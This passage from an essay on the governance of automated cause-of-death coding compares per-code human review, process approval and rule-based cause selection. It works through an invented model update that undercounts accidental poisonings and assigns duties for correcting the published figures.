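There are two good replies. First, many of the policies Green examined concern judgements about people, such as whether a defendant is likely to reoffend, where the right answer may never become clear. An office that codes deaths can have experts recode a sample to measure how well its reviewers do. Second, French coders usually recode a certificate rather than just approve it, and this demonstrably changes many codes. Neither reply justifies having a person approve every code if the office has not measured how well that works. But they show that human review can be worth having, which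 is compatible with Green's own proposal.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When something goes wrong, the operator takes the blame despite having had little control over the system, and so protects the system's reputation. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to take over in a confusing situation. Much of the later discussion focused on their mistakes, and less of it on how automation had shaped their task.

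A coder who had to approve hundreds of codes a day could end up in the same position. The record would show that coder 12 approved the wrong code at 3.42 pm, but not that managers had allowed one minute per certificate or that the screen had hidden the other codes the model suggested.

But operators can be at fault, and a rule that never held them responsible would give them less reason to be careful. A coder who has enough time, sees the whole certificate and can reject the suggestion has real control over the code. If that coder ignores a plain error, a manager can fairly raise it. Coders also face less public exposure than pilots because offices do not publish their names, so the risk Elish describes is more likely to appear in staff appraisals than in newspapers. An office can reduce that risk by matching each person's responsibility to what they could see and change.

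### The office approves the process

Under process approval, the head of statistics signs off a method instead of 133,000 separate codes. The office sets minimum standards for each cause, sends doubtful certificates to coders, audits a random sample and publishes the errors it finds. This suits models because a model that miscodes a phrase will usually do so on every similar certificate, so the office needs to find the pattern and correct it everywhere. It also fits the European code, which gives the head the authority to choose the method.

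France comes closest to this arrangement, and its results support the approach. Manual coding removed more than half of the model's disagreements with coders, even though the model still coded most of the certificates that Iris/MUSE rejected. The office also knows which causes are still coded less reliably, and this information is available to users.

Process approval has a serious weakness, though, because an office can set a threshold, miss it and publish anyway. For example, Boulet and colleagues openly report that some categories missed CépiDc's 97% precision target. A target limits what an office can publish only if missing it has consequences. The office could decide in advance that when a category misses the target, it will send more certificates to coders, merge the category with a larger one or attach a warning.

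The people who build a model may also be too confident in it. An office can adopt the American requirement for a reviewer who did not help develop the model. CépiDc's planned validation committee could do this job if some of its members came from outside the model team.

Approving the process also does little for someone concerned about one record. The head of statistics can say that the method gives the same code as a human coder 97% of the time, but not whether it did so for a particular death. In France, this matters mainly to researchers because families never receive the code. It would matter much more in a country where an individual code could affect a payment or appear on an official document.

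### Only published rules select the underlying cause

A third approach, which MedCoder already uses, limits the model to turning terms into codes, such as "CA breast" into C50.9. Only published rules determine which condition becomes the underlying cause, so anyone could follow the selection step by step and compare it with WHO's instructions. Countries would apply the same rules to the codes even if their language models differed.

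Agreement with coders on rejected French certificates is slightly lower, by 1.4 percentage points, than when a second model chooses. If the same gap applied to the 133,000 certificates that the model coded, about 1,900 more would differ from a coder's choice.

However, this comparison overstates how complete the rules are. Boulet and colleagues applied Iris/MUSE when it gave an unambiguous answer and otherwise kept the network's choice. Under a strict version of the proposal, coders would have to code the certificates that Iris/MUSE left unresolved. In the tests for the provisional 2018 and 2019 figures, it gave no clear answer for 16% of certificates. The share may be different now, but 16% of 133,000 certificates would be about 21,000, which would increase the coders' work by a fifth.

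Published rules also cannot correct a wrong code from the model. If the model wrongly codes "CA br" as lung cancer, the rules, correctly applied to that code, will select lung cancer. Even a published rule may produce a misleading total, as the American pregnancy checkbox did.

This approach settles how to choose the underlying cause, but someone still has to approve the model that codes the text, so it works best as part of an approved process. An office that values international comparability could reasonably accept 1,900 extra disagreements in exchange. The evidence best supports approving the process as a whole for most deaths, with individual approval for the small number of sensitive ones.

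### A model update that undercounts poisonings

An invented case shows how these arrangements differ. A country has 2,000 deaths from accidental poisoning in each of two years. Each year, the rule-based system codes 900 of them, coders 500 and the model 600. All the codes are right in the first year. The office updates the model before the second year, and the new version codes 240 of its 600 poisonings as drug dependence because it treats "mixed drug toxicity" as a sign of dependence.

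The office reports 1,760 deaths from accidental poisoning, an apparent fall of 12%. Recorded deaths from drug dependence rise by 240, so the total is still correct. The health ministry credits a prevention campaign for the fall. Four months later, a regional poison centre asks why its own count has not gone down.

Overall agreement, the usual headline measure, would not have revealed the problem, because 240 wrong codes among 640,000 deaths lower it by less than 0.04 percentage points. A precision target for poisonings would not have helped either. In its plan for the deaths of 2023, CépiDc set aside 832 certificates for coders to check in order to reach 97% precision for accidental poisoning. The model had already placed all 832 in that category, whereas the 240 missing deaths are in other categories.

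The confidence score might also have failed. CépiDc did not re-estimate the score's formula for the 2023 campaign, although it had retrained the network. If the office in this example did the same, the score would reflect the old model's weaknesses, and the new model's mistakes could receive high scores and pass without a check.

A random audit would have found the error if someone had looked at the results by cause. Suppose the rule-based system rejects 240,000 certificates and coders code one in ten of them without seeing the model's suggestion. That sample should include about 110 accidental poisonings. If the new model misplaces 40% of them, the office will find about 44 errors where the old model made none. Allowing for sampling error, the true error rate for these deaths is very likely to be between 30% and 50%. But those errors affect less than 0.2% of the 24,000 audited certificates,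 so a report that gave only overall agreement would not show them.

If a coder had approved every code instead, and coders had noticed 60% of the wrong ones, they would have corrected 144. The published figure would have been 1,904, an undercount of 5% rather than 12%. But with 20 coders, each would have seen only about 12 of the 240 certificates over the year and might not have recognised a pattern. When the error came to light, the record would have contained 96 wrong codes with a coder's name beside them. Elish's concern would apply here, because the fault lay in an update that the coders had neither chosen nor tested.

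The new model miscoded the phrase describing the poisoning, so rules for selecting the underlying cause would have started from the wrong code. Those rules would have helped only if the model had coded the poisoning correctly and then chosen the wrong condition as the underlying cause.

### Who does what

The duties below follow from what each person or body can control. The statistical codes state some directly, such as the duty to correct published errors. An office would need to fulfil others, such as testing an update cause by cause, to meet those codes.

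| Person or body | Before publication | After the error comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| Certifier | Names the drugs and describes the circumstances as far as possible | Answers questions about unclear certificates |
| Coder | Codes the assigned certificates by the rules and reports suspicious patterns | Recodes the affected certificates |
| Model team | Compares the old and new models for each cause and reports weak results | Finds the fault, measures its effect and restores the old model if necessary |
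| Supplier, if there is one | Announces changes and known faults, and keeps the old version available | Explains the fault and provides a repair |
| Head of statistics | Approves the update and the published figures | Corrects the series and tells users |
| Regulator | Sets standards and checks that offices follow them | Examines the office's response and publishes its findings |

If "mixed drug toxicity" was all the certifiers knew, they did nothing wrong, though more detail might still have prevented the error. CépiDc planned in 2026 to work on a tool that asks certifiers for clarification as they fill in the electronic form, and on a way to contact them again about certain sensitive deaths. Those measures would improve the information but would not make certifiers responsible for how a model codes it.

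If the model team looked only at overall agreement, it made the main mistake, and its manager should deal with that inside the office. The head of statistics has to answer for it outside the office, having approved the update and the release. The same applies if the model came from a supplier, because the supplier did not publish the statistic, though a contract may let the office recover some of its costs. Iris users have even less recourse, because BfArM limits its liability.

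The head should disclose the error before a perfect correction is ready. In the first few days, the office can put a warning on the published table and contact the ministry that used the figure. The model team can then run both versions of the model on the same certificates, as in a bridge study, to see which causes changed. Suppose the new model placed 1,000 certificates under drug dependence, including the 240 poisonings. Coders working at the French team's pace of about 500 certificates per working day could recode all 1,000 in two days.

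The office then publishes 2,000 poisonings instead of 1,760 and lowers the figure for drug dependence by 240. It marks both figures as corrected, explains why, and keeps the old ones available so people can understand earlier reports. It also sends the new data to Eurostat, WHO and the researchers who hold the individual records. If health-surveillance teams receive the model's unfinished predictions, they need a warning too.

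A note in the following year's report would not be enough, because people may already be making decisions with the wrong number. CépiDc used such a note to correct its 2022 count of certificates that never arrived, but that was a small matter. The European code requires offices to correct errors they discover, so CépiDc's usual practice of not revising figures after release would not justify leaving the wrong number in place.

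If the office fixed the model but didn't correct the old figure, it would create another false trend. If there were again 2,000 poisonings in the third year, the published number would rise by 14%, and the ministry might conclude that its campaign had stopped working.

In the United States, NCHS would have to make the correction. M-25-21 leaves federal standards on information quality in force, and the Information Quality Act lets people affected by a published error ask the agency to correct it. An AI regulator in Europe would probably have little to do, since the system is unlikely to be high-risk. The statistical regulator would be better placed to ask why the office had approved an update without checking its effect on each cause of death.
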